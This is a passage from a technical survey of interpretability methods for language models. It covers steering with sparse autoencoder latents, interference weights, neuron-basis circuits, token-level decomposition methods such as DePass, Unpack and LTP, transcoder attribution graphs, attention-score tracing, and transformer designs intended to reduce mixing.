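A latent may reliably indicate that a concept is present but still be a poor way to control how the model uses it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers generated about 382,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and applied several types of SAE to Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

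The first tests were correlational. Most latents were informative about only one concept, as one would hope, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best performance. Linear classifiers trained on the labels identified the concepts more accurately than any SAE, except when two concepts almost always occurred together in the training data.

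Most latents carried information about a single concept, but changing one altered many other concepts along with the intended one. For each concept, Mueller and colleagues took the latent most correlated with it, set that latent to five times its maximum strength, and measured the effect on all four concepts with classifiers on the model's last layer.

The effect on the target, divided by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts, averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and SAE. The sum covers about eight values, so a ratio of 0.3 means a typical side effect was roughly 40% as large as the intended one.

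Mueller and colleagues tested whether the side effects come from latents interacting in later layers. They changed two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly (R² of 0.98 to 1.00), so each tested latent affects several concepts by itself, and interactions between them don't explain the side effects. The sentences were simple and the interventions large, so the side effects may differ in size in ordinary text, but the experiment shows that a clean correlation doesn't guarantee selective control.

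*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers a possible explanation. It gives each latent two scores, both based on the tokens that the latent's direction promotes most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the latent. The output score measures how well they match the change in the generated text that results from strengthening the latent.

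Latents with high output scores were much more effective for steering than latents with high input scores, even when the latter seemed relevant to the concept. Mueller and colleagues describe the two groups as nearly disjoint. If so, a latent that cleanly detects a concept may be irrelevant to controlling it. The evidence comes from changing one latent at a time in residual-stream SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

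The gradient-based score f_k (D_k · g) reflects both roles. A latent that only detects a concept should have a high strength f_k but a small gradient term D_k · g, and therefore a low score. But the score measures the effect on only one chosen output, so finding the side effects that Mueller and colleagues found would require computing it for the other concepts too.

Splitting also complicates the choice of latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest correlations was not the best strategy for any of several tasks and steering methods. Latents whose directions closely resembled that of a trained classifier tended to steer about equally well. This suggests that a selection should include the split versions of a feature, not just the highest-ranked one.

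### Interference between connections

Even a perfect list of features would leave the connections between them mixed. If one layer writes feature i along direction d_i and a later layer reads feature j with the vector b_j, the effective connection between them, called a virtual weight, is b_j · d_i. Because the directions overlap, this weight is usually not zero, even if the connection does not help the model's computation.

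*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) demonstrates this with the small network from the earlier work on superposition, which compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Ideally, each output would depend only on the matching input, which requires 100 connections. The other 9,900 should be zero, but the compression makes many of them non-zero, and these are called interference weights.

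A second network, trained from a different random start, again had clearly positive useful weights, but its interference weights were unrelated to those in the first network. Discarding the small weights would work in this example, where the useful weights are also much larger, but it doesn't work in general. In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of connections, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size.

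Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. One depends on how the weight compares with its value in an ideal network that doesn't have to compress its features. Under the other, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the model's error. Both take too much computation for large models, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. With ten million features in each layer, two layers have 100 trillion possible connections. Criteria that need less computation, such as a weight's average attribution, looked promising in the toy model, but the researchers describe their results as very preliminary.

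Attribution for a single prompt avoids much of this problem, since an inactive latent contributes nothing, however large its weights are. Olah and colleagues give this as their main reason for studying such attributions. The problem returns when researchers infer a general mechanism from the weights. It can also arise within a single prompt, because the connection between two active features may be only interference.

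*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a clear case in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token of the incomplete word is "IN", and its largest direct weight supports "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make the predictions worse. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly trained SAE can't be the cause.

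The same prediction shows how interference can cancel in the output. The direct path from the input contributes most to "Mrs", the attention layer to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score, so looking only at each path's top token would miss the prediction.

To identify interference more generally, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million virtual weights. They estimated how much removing each one would change the output probabilities. By this measure, the connection from "IN" to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the most important ones from "IN", and the connection to "E" rose to second.

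Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the model's error by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Even after the larger cut, about 50 million virtual weights remain, many times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of virtual weights, nearly half helped the predictions on average. Removing interference therefore makes individual connections easier to read but doesn't produce a simple circuit. Turner and colleagues suspect that a simple circuit will require a better set of features.

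### Neurons instead of latents

The main argument for using SAEs in circuit analysis has been that their latents give much smaller circuits than neurons do, as Marks and colleagues found in a subject–verb agreement test. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such comparisons used the wrong neurons and a weak attribution method.

An MLP computes a long list of hidden activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its update to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of this update as neurons, but those entries have no special status, since one could rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. By contrast, the MLP applies its non-linear function to each hidden activation separately, which encourages features to align with individual activations during training.

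Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence types, they chose the highest-scoring units on 300 pairs of prompts and tested those units on 40 other pairs. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Relevance patching removed the remaining difference in size and used one backward pass instead of ten.

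On the order of 100 neurons, counting the same neuron at two positions as two, were enough to control the choice of verb. About 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the correct form. If anything, the comparison favoured the SAEs, because their circuits could include whole error vectors as single nodes.

The researchers also used neurons to trace how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity altered the model's top prediction. Changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

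One advantage of neurons for attribution is that they divide each MLP's update exactly, with no reconstruction error and no choice between dictionaries. The ambiguity in splitting a vector like (3, 2) therefore doesn't arise. But even a small circuit can be hard to understand, because a neuron can serve several unrelated features, as in the toy models of superposition, and its score is then a total over all of them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Neurons also divide only what the MLPs have written, not the embedding or the information that attention has copied from other positions.

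The result weakens the claim that finding small circuits requires SAEs, at least for MLPs and simple grammatical tasks, but it doesn't show that neurons are better labels for what a residual vector contains.

### Subspaces of several dimensions

A different approach divides the residual stream into a few larger parts. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, observe that many features exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a". Such features can share a small subspace with little interference, because only one of them is active at a time. Features from different groups do occur together, so storing the groups in orthogonal subspaces reduces interference between them. A toy network trained on two groups of 20 features learned to store them this way.

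The method finds the subspaces in a real model by learning a rotation of the residual stream and cutting the rotated vector into blocks. Training minimises the distance between each vector's block and the most similar block from another input. When a block contains a single group of features, the vectors in it lie along a few lines and have close neighbours, but when it mixes two groups, they spread over many combinations and lie further apart. The method merges two blocks if they still share too much information.

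Huang and Hahn tested this on five pieces of information that earlier research had located in GPT-2 small. They patched one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was, on a scale where 0 means it is spread evenly across subspaces and values near 1 mean that almost all of it is in one. Their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made from clusters of SAE latents and 0.21 for random ones. The 0.71 is biased upward because they chose the best of 24 settings on these same tests, but 22 of the 24 scored above 0.56.

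Some of the subspaces separate a position's own token from information from elsewhere. After the fifth layer of GPT-2 small, one subspace mostly holds the current token, another the previous token, a third the position in the text and a fourth the general topic. In the test that required the previous token, patching its subspace had an effect of 3.60, while patching any other subspace had an effect of at most 0.03. Two of the eleven subspaces in this layer had no clear interpretation.

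This kind of split suits gradient scores. Each subspace's score is the dot product of the gradient with its part of the vector. Because the subspaces are orthogonal and fill the whole space, the scores add up to g · x with no error term. If the features within a subspace are mutually exclusive, their contributions can't cancel. But the subspaces are coarse: the smallest had 32 dimensions, so a simple property such as sentiment may share a subspace with something unrelated.

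Huang and Hahn also tried to trace a subspace's content back to the input tokens, much as CaFE does for image patches. They used integrated gradients with ten steps and held the attention weights constant. The scores were usually too concentrated on the most recent token, possibly because its vector reaches the subspace directly through the residual connection, while information from earlier tokens has to pass through attention. Huang and Hahn advise caution in using the scores. They expect better token attribution to become more important in larger models, which may depend more on distant parts of the text.

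## Following contributions through the forward pass

The methods so far start with a vector that already mixes information from many tokens, then try to attribute it to those tokens. Another approach is to keep the contributions separate while the model runs. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) did this for selected parts of a transformer, down to single attention heads at single positions. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) split every residual vector into one component per input token and carried all the components through the whole network.

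### One component per input token

Let c_{t,s} be the part of the vector x_t at position t that comes from input token s, so that x_t = Σ_s c_{t,s}. At the embedding layer, c_{t,t} is the token's own embedding and all other components are zero. DePass first runs the model normally and records its attention weights, normalisation divisors and MLP activations. It then repeats the computation on the components, with these values held fixed.

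Normalisation divides each component by the divisor of the full vector. An attention head with weights A_{t,u} and copying matrix W adds the following to each component:

c_{t,s} gains Σ_u A_{t,u} W c_{u,s}

The label s stays the same however many positions the information passes through. Information that reaches "is" from "capital" by way of "France" still counts as information from "capital". DePass keeps the vectors themselves, while ALTI keeps only their proportions.

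At the last position T, the score of token s is w · c_{T,s}, where w is the output vector of the predicted token and c_{T,s} is the component from s after the final normalisation. The scores of all the tokens add up exactly to the predicted token's logit.

DePass separates contributions by token, which can prevent some of the cancellation described earlier. Suppose the final vector is (3, 2), the output vector is (2, −3), and one token contributed (3, 0) while another contributed (0, 2). The two tokens score +6 and −6, although the position as a whole scores 0. But if a single token contributed both features, its component is (3, 2) and its score is 0. DePass can separate those features only if it is given their directions.

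The components don't depend on which output is being explained, so a single decomposed pass gives scores for every token in the vocabulary. Hong and colleagues report the scores for "The capital of France is" with two possible continuations.

| Continuation | "capital" | "France" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 8.94 | 5.06 | 1.20 |
| "known" | 6.00 | 1.80 | 1.41 |
| Difference | 2.94 | 3.26 | −0.21 |

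The score for "France" now includes what that token contributed at the position of "is". "France" has a lower score for the "Paris" logit than "capital" does, but "capital" also raises the "known" logit a good deal. "France" has the highest score for the difference between the two logits.

### Dividing an MLP's output

Attention with fixed weights is linear, so there is only one way to carry the components through it. An MLP neuron is different because it applies a non-linear function to the sum of all the components. DePass measures how strongly each component drives neuron k, using the neuron's input vector f_k, and turns the results into shares with a softmax:

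share_s = exp(f_k · c_{t,s}) / Σ_u exp(f_k · c_{t,u})

Each component then receives its share of the neuron's output. Any other shares that add up to 1 would also preserve the total, so preserving it is no reason to prefer this rule.

For example, suppose two tokens contribute 2 and −1 to the input of a ReLU neuron, whose output is therefore 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax shares | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
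| Proportional shares | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Fall in output after deleting only this token | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The second token inhibits the neuron, yet the softmax gives it a small positive share. Tokens that contribute nothing also receive a share, because exp(0) is 1. If one token contributes 2 and 99 others contribute 0, the contributing token gets only about 7% of the output.

The softmax rule also makes the scores depend on how finely one divides the input. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the two pieces of "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43. Treating the word as a single component from the start gives it a score of 6.38, and most of the difference goes to other words. Proportional shares would give the word the same total either way.

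Hong and colleagues describe the softmax rule as heuristic in origin and justify it by its results. On factual prompts with Llama 2 7B, they removed the top 10% of tokens and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. The change was 80.8% with the softmax rule, 59.4% with proportional shares, and 64.8% with a third rule, which subtracts the smallest contribution from all of them before dividing by their sum. The result for proportional shares may be lower because they become very large when positive and negative contributions almost cancel.

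### What the components can trace

Hong and colleagues compared DePass with gradient and attention methods on factual prompts and on completing a sentence with the right person's name. In Llama 2 13B, removing the tokens DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the correct answer more than removing the other methods' highest-ranked tokens did. When they kept only each method's highest-ranked tokens, the methods performed about equally well, with attention-based methods slightly ahead.

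Another experiment tests the difference between a position and a token more directly. The prompts contained a false statement followed by a question. An earlier method, TACS, applies a linear classifier to the vector at each position and removes the tokens at positions it classifies as untruthful. Hong and colleagues used the same classifier and removed the same number of tokens, but chose the input tokens that contributed most to the classifier's output at those positions.

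Adding the false statement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on factual completions from 60.6% to 3.3%. Removing tokens by position raised it to 16.0%, while removing the traced tokens raised it to 59.2%. Tracing did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the other two, both Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions, removal by position did better by 3.6 and 8.2 percentage points.

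The same components can show which tokens activate a sparse autoencoder's latent. In a text about climate change and urban planning, a latent for climate change had a strength of 7.5 at the word "environmental". The earlier word "climate" contributed 9.4, and "environmental" itself contributed −0.7. A backward method such as CaFE needs a separate pass for each latent at each position, whereas DePass can calculate the contributions to every latent at every position from one decomposition. These results are from case studies, and Hong and colleagues did not check them by changing the tokens.

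DePass can also start in the middle of the network and separate features instead of tokens. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, Hong and colleagues split each vector into a part that identifies the language of the text and a part at right angles to it. They asked for a Dutch mathematician's native language in English, French and German, and carried both parts through to the output. The language part produced words such as the German "nicht" and "keine". The other part produced "Dutch" or "Holland" in all three languages.

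DePass needs a lot of computation for long prompts. With 1,000 tokens, it has to keep about half a million components per layer, even if it skips those that must be zero because no position can attend to later tokens.

### Tracing credit through queries and keys

DePass credits a token for the information a head copies from it, but not for influencing where the head attends. Unpack, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, credits a token for both. It also needs only one ordinary forward pass, but works backwards from the result.

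Unpack treats both attention heads and MLPs as weighted sums of values. For a head, the values come from the source positions, and the weights are the attention weights. For an MLP, the values are the output vectors of the neurons, and the weights are the neurons' activations.

Unpack starts with the direct contribution of each head, MLP and embedding to the target's logit. It then repeats two steps until all the credit reaches the embeddings. First, it divides a component's credit among its source positions or neurons, according to how much each added to the output in the relevant direction. Then it divides each share among the earlier components responsible for it.

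For a neuron, these are the components that contributed to its input. For a head, Unpack follows three branches and gives each one third of the credit. The value branch goes to the components that wrote the copied information, the key branch to those that made the source position attract attention, and the query branch to those that made the current position attend to the source.

The shares are proportional to signed contributions, so they can explode when the contributions nearly cancel. Unpack therefore divides by

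the larger of |Σ r_i| and 0.8 × Σ |r_i|

where r_i are the contributions, and keeps the sign of their sum. For contributions of 5 and −4, ordinary division by their sum would give shares of 5 and −4. Unpack divides by 7.2 instead, which gives 0.69 and −0.56. The shares now add up to only 0.14, so most of the credit disappears at this step. The method gives up an exact total in exchange for stable scores.

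*Every Component Is a Lookup* checks the recovered routes against a circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 small by patching. The circuit handles the name task, in which the prompt mentions one of two people twice and the answer is the other person's name. Name mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that they avoid the repeated name.

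Across 100 prompts, Unpack always found S-inhibition heads in the query branch of the name movers, with a median rank of 1 among heads after layer 0. In the key branch, they appeared only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. In at least 95% of cases, Unpack also found the two other connections it tested in the expected branches.

Heads and MLPs in layer 0 also received high credit, and including them pushed some of the known components down the ranking. To investigate, the researchers compared the prompts with matched controls in which no name is repeated, so the model doesn't need the circuit. They recorded how often each component appeared among the inputs to the three known connections.

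Components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the controls, and those in layers 7 and 8 appeared about 15 points less often. For other components, the drop was at most 19 points. Layer-0 components barely changed, so they received high credit whether or not the task was present. The paper compares them to a bias term, which adds the same amount for every input.

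High credit on a single prompt therefore doesn't show that a component matters specifically for the task. Layer 0 could still be essential, since a component needed for every prompt would show the same pattern. The diagnosis also requires a suitable control prompt. The researchers had none for a second task, in which the model must complete a date with a later year.

For input tokens, *Every Component Is a Lookup* repeats the token-removal test used for AttnLRP on 300 sentences. Unpack scored 0.085, AttnLRP 0.066 and a random ranking −0.001. Information Flow Routes scored 0.084, although its attribution scores are never negative and don't depend on which output token is being explained. Getting the sign right or explaining the particular prediction evidently adds little to a method's score on this test.

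### Sending the target backwards

If all the recorded values stay fixed and the network is linear, there are two ways to compute the same score. Let F be the matrix that carries an embedding x to the final position. Then

w · (F x) = (Fᵀ w) · x

The left side carries each embedding forward and compares it with the output vector w, while the right side carries w backward once and compares the result with every embedding. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) uses the right-hand form. Its method, LTP, computes a vector that serves as a gradient for every position and layer, so one backward pass can score all tokens, heads and neurons.

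LTP also has to choose how much credit to send through each input of a head. These are the three methods' choices:

| Method | Value | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| DePass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unpack | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| LTP | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

LTP uses the half rule for gated MLPs. With these settings, it is very similar to AttnLRP, from which it also takes its treatment of the softmax. It is best understood as a corrected gradient, although Jantsch and colleagues present it as a decomposition method.

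The tests of LTP on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct replaced the embeddings of selected tokens with zeros. Disruption is the area under the probability curve as tokens are removed, most important first, so lower is better. Recovery is the area when only the most important tokens are kept. The table gives recovery minus disruption for factual completions (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb).

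| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

LTP had the best total on all three datasets, but mean attention came close on SQuAD. DePass did worse than a random order on the film reviews. Jantsch and colleagues attribute LTP's lead on the reviews to its use of both content (values and the ungated factor in each MLP) and control (attention scores and gates), which they say lets it accumulate evidence spread over many words. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the method most similar to LTP, so it doesn't show whether LTP improves on it.

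For heads and neurons, the corresponding totals on Known 1000 were 123.50 for LTP and 81.39 for attribution patching. On the name task, they were 86.87 and 84.39. Ranking the heads by the size of their activations did better there, with 92.92. A recovery above 100 means the selected components make the model more confident than the whole network does. LTP is good at finding components that support the answer, but restoring only these leaves out the ones that oppose it.

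Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with exact activation patching for all 1,024 heads on the name task. The linear correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39 because about 900 heads have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. Among heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905.

LTP's scores don't add up to the logit, mainly because of how it handles the softmax. The gap was 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient × input. But LTP is faster than DePass, taking 129 seconds on SQuAD compared with 5,452.

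The best way to divide the credit depends on the purpose. When Jantsch and colleagues varied the weights on Known 1000, scores for input tokens were most faithful with 50% to 70% of the credit on values and the corresponding MLP inputs. Scores for components were best with about 20%. No single split is correct, because each combines what a head copies and where it attends in a different proportion.

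### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

DePass and Unpack need a rule for MLPs because a neuron's output is a non-linear function of a mixed input. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It has sparse latents like those of a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so its latents stand in for the MLP's computation.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer version. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer l is

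ŷ^l = D^{1→l} a^1 + D^{2→l} a^2 + … + D^{l→l} a^l

where a^k lists the strengths of the latents that read at layer k, and D^{k→l} contains their output directions for layer l.

They trained such transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, replaced the MLPs, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

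Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to explain a single prompt. They add the transcoder's error at every layer and position as a constant, and fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their original values. The local replacement model then produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

Every direct route between two latents is now linear. The first latent adds its direction to the residual stream, heads with fixed weights may copy it to other positions, fixed divisors rescale it, and the second latent reads the result with a dot product. The effect on the second latent's input is

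edge = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the strength of the first latent and w_{s→t} is the gradient of the second latent's input with respect to that strength. Because the function is linear, this gradient is the same for small and large changes, and gradient × activation gives the exact contribution. The researchers compute it with an ordinary backward pass that blocks the routes through the original MLPs, the attention weights and the divisors.

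Suppose a latent for France has strength 4, a head attends to it from "is" with weight 0.75, and each unit that arrives adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Paris" latent. The edge is 4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.5. If a latent for capitals adds 1 and an error term subtracts 0.5, the total input is 2. Deleting the France latent lowers this input by exactly 1.5, to 0.5.

Deleting one latent can reduce another's strength by more than the drop in its input, because a latent is active only if its input exceeds a threshold. Above the threshold, its strength equals its input. With a threshold of 1, deleting the France latent switches "say Paris" off, reducing the strength of "say Paris" from 2 to 0. Gradients are exact for each direct connection, but they may not be for a longer route, which passes through other latents and their thresholds.

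### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows these connections for one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents at each position, the token embeddings, the errors and the output logits. The graph addresses both kinds of mixing, since the latents divide the vector into features and the edges show which positions those features came from. A full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that generates such graphs for open-weight models.

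The errors are nodes without inputs, so every route traced back to one ends there. The replacement score measures how much of the influence from the input to the output avoids them. In an example with 10 million latents, it was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a smaller gain of 0.04 over separate transcoders with the same number of active latents, averaged over 100 prompts. For one obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes at the prompt's tokens were errors, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

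Cross-layer latents also make the graphs shorter, which can hide steps. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder represented them all with latents in layer 1. In the longer graph, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced one another. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph misses part of its mechanism.

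The local replacement matches the original model only for the unchanged prompt, so an edge that is exact in the replacement can still be only an estimate for the original. Ameisen and colleagues altered activations in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first latent in the original model.

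Whether transcoders are the best replacement is also uncertain. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures both how well a replacement predicts each MLP's output and how well the whole model works with the replacements in place. Transcoders predicted MLP outputs better than one version of the original MLPs that used only some of their neurons, but worse than another. With transcoders in place, the model's predictions changed substantially more than with any of the neuron versions. The paper also finds that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise".

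### What frozen attention hides

Attribution with fixed attention weights shows what a head copied but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model found "Sally" because the word came after an earlier "Aunt".

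The omission is worse in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but leaves out how the model came to attend to that option. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) describes an attempt to give attention layers their own latents, which show both what information moves and where it goes. Each latent of a multi-token transcoder reads the vector at a source position, moves its activation to other positions using a learned combination of the layer's attention patterns, and writes a direction there.

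When Jermyn and colleagues limited each latent to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error. This suggests that heads share features much as neurons do. If so, the score of one head is also a total over several behaviours. The results are preliminary, and the latents reuse the model's own attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise.

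The same team tried to explain attention patterns by learning matching pairs of query and key latents. In almost every version, about 1,000 latents accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and all of these served induction, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The team also struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately with only a few active latents.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, instead use latents from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the vectors at the query position q and the key position k. If one writes both vectors as sums of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

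x_qᵀ M x_k = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ M d_j) + terms with biases and errors

Here a_i and b_j are the latents' strengths at the two positions, d_i and d_j are their directions, and the matrix M combines the head's query and key weights. Each term is the amount by which one pair of latents raised or lowered the score.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads responded to latents for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had copied information to the position of "Sally" indicating that the previous word was "Aunt". To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the latents for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where the selected heads compute their keys. The model then predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally".

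In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to latents that mark a correct answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened these latents on option B and added them to another option, which changed the model's answer.

A third example shows why it matters which head carries a connection. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depend on information from similar latents at the word "banana", but different heads carry it. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the attention of one group of heads and lowers that of another, while "banana" and "red" does the opposite. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

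The method is somewhat less exact than transcoders. The number of routes through attention heads between two latents grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so Kamath and colleagues place residual-stream latents at every layer and compute effects only between neighbouring layers. Because these latents don't replace the MLPs, effects through an MLP remain non-linear, and their gradients may apply only to the particular prompt.

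The number of pairs is another difficulty. With 100 active latents at each position, a single attention score involves 10,000 pairs of latents. The method also explains scores before the softmax, while the final weight depends on how the scores at different positions compare. A pair that raises every score equally has no effect on where the head attends. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for every position, but they still have to look for important competing positions by hand.

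Other researchers look for the relevant directions without training a dictionary. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that earlier components write at one position and that cause a later head to attend to that position. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* extends this method to trace a circuit from one forward pass, with no replacement model or patching. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space in which queries and keys interact into a few small subspaces. In large language models, it finds subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, the information that links related items in a text.

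## Training transformers that mix less

The methods described so far take a trained model as it is. Some researchers instead change the architecture or training so that there is less mixing to undo. None of the main studies compared the accuracy of gradient scores between such a model and an ordinary one, so the benefit for attribution is an inference.

### A frozen stream for the tokens

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, divide the vector at each position into two parts. The token stream τ_t is the embedding of the position's own token and never changes. The context stream c_t starts at zero and collects all the updates. For a single head, and without normalisation, each layer computes

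new c_t = c_t + Σ_s A_{t,s} τ_s + MLP(τ_t + c_t)

The model combines the streams at the end, when it computes the logits from τ_t + c_t, hence the name Late Fusion Architecture. The paper describes the token stream as carrying position, although its equations include only the token embedding.

The two streams are only partly independent. The model writes to them separately, but the MLP reads their sum, and the queries and keys that determine the attention weights also come from that sum. Separate writing alone changes little, because subtracting the embedding from the residual vector in an ordinary transformer gives the same two parts.

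The more important constraint is that attention heads copy only embeddings, never the context stream of another position, so a token's content can't reach one position by way of another. Whatever the MLP computes at a position can affect later positions only by changing how much those positions attend to it. In the prompt about France, a head at "is" would copy the embedding of "France", so the source would be unambiguous. This should make token attribution easier, but Kerce and Fox did not test gradient attribution. The design also doesn't separate the features within a vector.

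They trained four six-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 22.2 million | 1.811 | – |
| Frozen token stream only | 21.2 million | 1.840 | 1.6% |
| Late Fusion (separate channels for each head) | 18.5 million | 1.906 | 5.2% |
| Separate channels in the MLP too | 13.4 million | 2.102 | 16.0% |

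The constrained models are also smaller, which may account for part of the increase.

The main intervention test used sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", where "it" should refer to the key whichever object comes last. Kerce and Fox switched off the heads whose attention depended most on the order of the nouns, then measured how much more attention the model still gave to the tool (the key) than to the container (the box). If position and meaning are separate, this difference should remain.

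The effect size (Cohen's d, the change measured in standard deviations) was −0.158 for Late Fusion, −0.298 for the standard transformer and −0.672 for the most constrained model. The paper emphasises that the effect in the most constrained model was 4.2 times as large as in Late Fusion. The effect in the standard transformer was only 1.9 times as large as in Late Fusion.

Even this may overstate the benefit. The preference for the tool fell by 86% in the Late Fusion model (from 0.0058 to 0.0008) and by 66% in the most constrained model (from 0.0201 to 0.0068). Late Fusion's effect size is therefore small partly because its preference was weak to begin with. The test also measures attention weights, not predictions.

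Late Fusion did better on a simpler measure. When the two nouns swapped places, an average of 42% of its heads kept favouring the same object, compared with 19% in the standard transformer. These averages cover only three pairs of sentences.

### A prediction at every layer

Redundancy can hide a component's importance from both gradients and single deletions. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried to reduce it by changing the training objective. The paper compares two models with the same two-stream architecture and the same training data, a set of school-level texts. The control learns only from the error of its final prediction. The other model also has to predict the next token from the vector after each earlier layer:

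loss = E_6 + 0.1 × (1/6 E_1 + 2/6 E_2 + … + 5/6 E_5)

where E_l is the prediction error after layer l. Both models have six layers, and their dimensions imply about 30 million parameters each. Kerce reports no validation loss, so the cost in performance is unknown, and did not test gradient attribution.

The frozen stream probably contributes nothing in this version. The heads copy from the full vector τ + c, so adding τ to both sides of the update rule gives the ordinary residual stream.

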